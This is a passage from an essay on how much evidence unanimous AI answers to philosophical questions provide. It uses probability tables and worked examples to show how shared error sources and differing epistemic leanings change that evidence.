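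(c · 0.8 + (1 − c) · 0.8^n) to (c · 0.2 + (1 − c) · 0.2^n).

| Number of systems, all in agreement | Chance they are right if errors are independent | If they share a source on 10% of questions | If they share a source on 50% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

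If five independent systems that are each right 80 percent of the time agree on an answer, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 1,000. If they share a source on just a tenth of the questions, it is about 1 in 20. Adding more systems then makes their agreement less convincing. A hundred independent systems would almost never be unanimous, so if a hundred systems do agree, the answer almost certainly came from the shared source. Their agreement is then no better evidence than one system's opinion, and it is almost no evidence if the source is right only half the time on philosophical questions.

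Researchers can measure how often systems agree on philosophical questions, but without known answers they can't tell whether the agreement comes from accuracy or copying. Suppose five systems are unanimous on 95 percent of the questions. Each might be right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, since 0.99^5 is about 0.95. Or they might nearly always repeat a source that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if one system assigns a claim a probability of 90 percent and another assigns it 10 percent, one of them is badly wrong whether the claim is true or false.

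Different epistemic constitutions could still make agreement more informative, especially when a system reaches a conclusion that its constitution disposes it against. Suppose one system readily accepts claims of a certain kind, including 90 percent of the true ones and 70 percent of the false ones. If a claim starts at even odds, the system's acceptance raises its probability to only 56 percent. A more reluctant system accepts 30 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, so its acceptance raises the probability to 75 percent. Similarly, an AI that puts general principles first would be reluctant to accept an exception based on an intuition about one case, so its acceptance would be stronger evidence for the exception than acceptance by an AI that puts such intuitions first.

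This requires developers to know which way each system leans. They can give two systems opposite attitudes to principles and intuitions because philosophers already recognise that difference. But if all human writing shares a mistake nobody has noticed, no one would know to train a system that leans the other way.
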